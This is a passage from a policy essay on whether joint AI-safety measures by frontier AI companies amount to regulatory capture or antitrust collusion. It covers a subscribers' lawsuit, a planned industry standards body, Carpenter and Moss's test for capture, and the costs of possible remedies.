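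Most of the experts favoured guidance from the antitrust agencies. In a business review letter, for example, the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Companies would have to specify their plan before they began, and the department could object to clauses that went beyond safety. But the letter would not stop a customer or a state from suing.

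### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four customers had already filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now called. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, and ask for triple damages and an order to stop the agreement.

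Stan reports that the complaint uses no leaked documents and does not claim that the companies' fears are fake. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and says the companies made their agreement entirely "in public". It also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

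The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts suggesting that competitors agreed, not just that they behaved alike. Praising an essay is not the same as agreeing on a speed, a date or a penalty. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is better evidence, but that work may have been about standards rather than pace. Treating a request for legal permission as proof of guilt would also be a bad rule, because companies would stop asking.

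The plaintiffs' principle is more persuasive than their evidence. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, fears that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models pass a set level of danger, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's November proposal for legislation moves in that direction, so he and the plaintiffs agree more than the lawsuit suggests.

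### A standards body without a government

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have acknowledged working on a body to set common safety standards. They began discussing it before Amodei's essay (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*), and OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

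Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The founders were then still considering candidates for chief executive and had not explained how the body would enforce its rules.

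They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. But FINRA works under a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but they went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Their version therefore lacks the part of the FINRA model that does most to prevent members from using the organisation against outsiders, and the administration is partly to blame.

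A private safety standard can keep competitors out even if the law doesn't require anyone to follow it. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a fire-safety code that many states and cities adopted as law. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic pipes lost 394 to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued the largest steel-pipe company, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it.

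The Standards Authority could have a similar effect if hospitals, banks or insurers began to require its certificate. A start-up would then have to pass tests written by three of its competitors, and a developer of open-weight models might be unable to pass at all. The founders could reduce this danger by publishing the tests, charging small applicants low fees, and giving most votes to people who don't work for any member. Antitrust law allows such standard-setting, and one of the Chamber's experts thought a standards body might handle safety without any exemption.

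### Whom a slowdown would hold back

Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei made his proposal and, as Karpf points out, was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown would let it spend less on training without losing its place, which new shareholders would probably welcome. Amodei wrote that developers could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but cartels also preserve their members' positions.

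Whether the leader keeps its lead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some ability test, a rival's scores 90, and both improve by 10 points a quarter. If an agreement halves everyone's speed, they reach 120 and 110 after a year, and the leader is still 10 points ahead. If instead nobody may go above 105 until outside testers are satisfied, the leader has to stop almost at once and the rival catches up within two quarters. Amodei's proposals allow either kind. He speaks of limiting the rate of progress, which would protect Anthropic's lead, and also of waiting for evaluators to confirm that a model is safe, which would hold back the most advanced developer first.

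Companies outside the agreement could undermine it whether it is a cartel or a safety pact. If the best open-weight models are about three months behind, as Raschka estimated, customers could turn to them when the leaders slowed down or raised their prices, making a cartel less profitable. A safety pact would also be less useful, since a developer that had not joined could soon reach the dangerous level itself. The obvious remedy is to slow the outsiders too, and Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls on China while it seeks an agreement. Such controls might be essential to a real safety pact, but they would be just as useful to a cartel.

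## How to tell whether a safety measure is being captured

Most accusations of capture in AI policy rest on showing that a company would gain from a rule. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a much stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone could prove the claim wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

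Few famous cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's airline example, comes closest, but even there they find proof of the airlines' intent and action elusive. In another classic case, the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. In *Conclusion*, the book's final chapter, Moss and Carpenter find essentially no evidence that the stations exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

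Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real capture. Historians can tolerate those misses, but legislators have to vote before anyone has seen the companies' internal emails.

### Whether to repair a rule or scrap it

Even proven capture does not settle what to do about a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off without it or with a completely new one. Their arithmetic is simple:

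net benefit = B − K − C

B is the benefit the rule would have without capture, K is its cost, and C is what the public loses through capture. Suppose an audit law should prevent $100 million of harm a year at a cost of $30 million. If lobbying reduces its value by $50 million a year, the law is still worth $20 million a year and needs repair. If lobbying reduces its value by $80 million, the public is $10 million a year worse off than with no law. Even a rule written entirely to please an industry is only weakly captured if it leaves the public better off than no rule would.

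The comparison is with a world without this particular rule, which matters when a federal law preempts state laws. If a federal law worth $20 million a year to the public displaced state laws worth $50 million, the public would be $30 million a year worse off, so capture could be strong even though the federal law did some good.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that creates barriers to entry from "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken a rule or its enforcement. They think corrosive capture is now probably much more common. In AI policy, critics who say that regulation creates a moat are describing barriers to entry, while those who complain that the law is weak are describing corrosive capture. Deregulation can remove barriers to entry, but it would give companies that had weakened a rule more of what they wanted.

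### Six questions to ask before backing a measure

The first question is who drafted the measure. It is worrying if the regulated companies wrote it and nobody of comparable expertise checked their work. But officials often need the companies' knowledge. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that in very complex industries a rule may seem to favour companies even when the regulator is doing its best for the public. The alternatives to such a rule may be to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Companies can also influence a measure drafted by public officials, and they won many of the changes they wanted to SB 1047 through amendments. Comparing successive drafts and finding out who asked for each change is therefore usually more informative than knowing the bill's official author.

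The next test is whether the measure costs its corporate backers less than their rivals. If the backers already comply and their rivals would have to spend heavily, the backers have a selfish reason to support it. But a rule can cost rivals more without having been captured. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms, and called this "predation by regulation". Carpenter and Moss consider that far too much to infer from a correlation. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The test can also miss a captured rule, because a company may profit from higher fixed costs even when it pays as much as its rivals.

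A measure also needs someone outside the company who can enforce it. If only the company, or a body it pays for, can act on a violation, the measure is little better than a promise. However, a regulator with legal powers may not use them. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter as proof that the railways had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested observer expected. Still, the letter is a good reason to check a regulator's budget and record as well as its powers.

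A company that can change a safety measure on its own can weaken it when it begins to matter, as Anthropic's critics say happened with its pledge to pause. But a company may also use that freedom to make the measure stricter, and a rule that nobody can revise quickly may keep companies running obsolete tests. It helps to ask whether the company must announce and explain a change, and whether anyone can stop it.

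Some measures do harm mainly by replacing a stronger rule. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss give this as an example of how preemption can serve deregulation. A company that offers a pledge on condition that legislators drop a bill raises the same worry. But it is a mistake to compare a measure with an ideal law that had no chance of passing. Senator Warner's bill, for example, was already in trouble before the Accord, which looks like a substitute for it.

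The last test is whether the sponsors would still want the measure if they fell behind. If a rule freezes the current ranking of companies, its sponsors may lose interest once they are no longer first. But nobody can know this in advance, and sponsors can change their minds for other reasons. OpenAI's loss of interest in licensing, for example, followed both the arrival of close rivals and a change of administration. A company that is behind may also want a slowdown for the selfish reason that it would have time to catch up.

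### SB 53 and the Standards Authority

California's transparency law and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning get very different answers.

| Question | SB 53 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it? | A state senator, using an expert panel's report | The three companies |
| Does it cost its backers more than their rivals? | More than small rivals, about the same as other frontier developers | Unknown until there are fees, tests and membership rules |
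| Can an outsider enforce it? | Yes, the state's attorney general | Not as planned |
| Can a company change it alone? | It can rewrite its own safety plan, but not the law | Perhaps not alone, but the founders might together |
| Does it replace a stronger rule? | Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill | It might make a public regulator seem unnecessary |
| Would its sponsors want it if they fell behind? | Probably, since it costs them little | Unclear |

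SB 53 is unlikely to be a moat, but it could plausibly be a case of corrosive capture. Someone alleging capture would argue that the public interest required outside audits and liability, that SB 53 has neither, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta openly fought the earlier bill that had both. It is hard to show that the companies caused the change, because Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, and the bill's opponents included politicians and academics with no frontier model to protect. Records of who asked legislators to remove the audit requirement from SB 53's own draft would help to show whether they did.

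Even if the accusation is true, the capture is probably weak. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and makes companies publish their plans, apparently at little cost. It also hasn't stopped California from considering further measures. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies. If legislators drop those proposals because SB 53 already exists, the answer to the fifth question will look worse.

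The answers for the Standards Authority are more worrying, but many are provisional. Some details come from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Meta and many open-source developers are likely to be outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. At first, then, the founders would bear the costs and their rivals would not, which is the reverse of a moat. But the authority itself would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, and some people in the industry already fear that it will become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say over the standards.

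According to the same article, the White House's draft order for a public–private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. This makes it harder to tell whether the authority replaces something stronger. Its founders did not simply choose private rules over public ones, but their success could still weaken the case for a public regulator.

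Lawfare names three features that distinguish a supervised self-regulator such as FINRA from voluntary self-regulation: statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The planned authority has none of them. Strictly speaking, it is too early to call it captured, because there is no regulation yet that the companies could have shaped in their favor. That could change if a government adopts the authority's standards.

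### What the remedies would cost

Kevin Wei and colleagues, who interviewed the 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research and policy work independently of the industry, and tightening transparency and ethics rules. That expertise is expensive by government standards. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Hiring a hundred would cost $100 million a year, which is less than fourteen hours of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. The individual salaries are a bigger obstacle than the total, because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million.

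Following Metcalf's advice to be cautious in making the rules costs little money, but it takes time, during which the companies remain unregulated. Publicity also costs little money. Moss and Carpenter note that Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after the national press had reported on the contamination at Love Canal. But this kind of publicity tends to need a disaster first.

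Public funding for evaluators would address Karpf's worry about who pays them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that AI companies should not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", though the industry could fund shared testing equipment. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, within limits set by statute. That would spare taxpayers and prevent a single developer from threatening to withdraw its money, but AI companies would still bear much of the cost through higher prices.

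The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill now before Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three current proposals, none of which overrides stronger state laws, but objects that most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Government evaluators also answer to politicians. After the informal restrictions of June 2026, a developer could reasonably fear that an administration would use a test result to punish it.

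*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes a different solution. The government would set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one. Competition should encourage better methods of oversight, but it might also encourage leniency, because the companies would be the customers. The government would therefore still need enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator and revoke its licence. Clark's job at an AI company is a reason to ask the first question about this plan, but not a reason to reject it.

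Thomas prefers a single self-regulator under a public supervisor. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would likewise give independent members a majority of two or three. The supervisor, not the self-regulator, would decide which companies the rules cover, because incumbents would be tempted to set the scope in their own favor. If the self-regulator failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could impose its own.

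Such a body needs a statute for its full powers, and its independence may not last. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members of a board acquire conflicts of interest over time. The Cato Institute recounts that Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power over private financial regulators in 1975, after gaps in their work had become clear. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes that self-regulators could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* suggests that any compulsory scheme should expire after five years unless it has proved its worth. Expiry would make it easier to abolish a captured body, but it would also give the industry a regular chance to end an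 effective one.

Regulating companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would reduce the damage done by outdated thresholds. But under this or any other form of close supervision, officials who spend years overseeing the same five to ten companies may come to see the world as those companies do. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it can happen without bribes or job offers. Moss and Carpenter mention his suggestion that agencies appoint internal "devil's advocates" to argue the other side, which would mean paying a few salaries and accepting some delay.

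Limits on moving between regulator and industry address the more familiar danger, that officials will favor companies that might later hire them. Carpenter and Moss describe an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote for industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. They treat this as grounds for suspicion, not proof. A ban on such moves would make it unusually hard for regulators to hire in AI, because so few people can test a frontier model. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year in industry would give up most of that during a one-year ban, and so might never join the government. A narrower rule could stop former officials from lobbying their old agency but leave them free to do technical work. McCarty instead suggests giving government specialists training and careers that do not depend on the industry,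 so that fewer need to leave.
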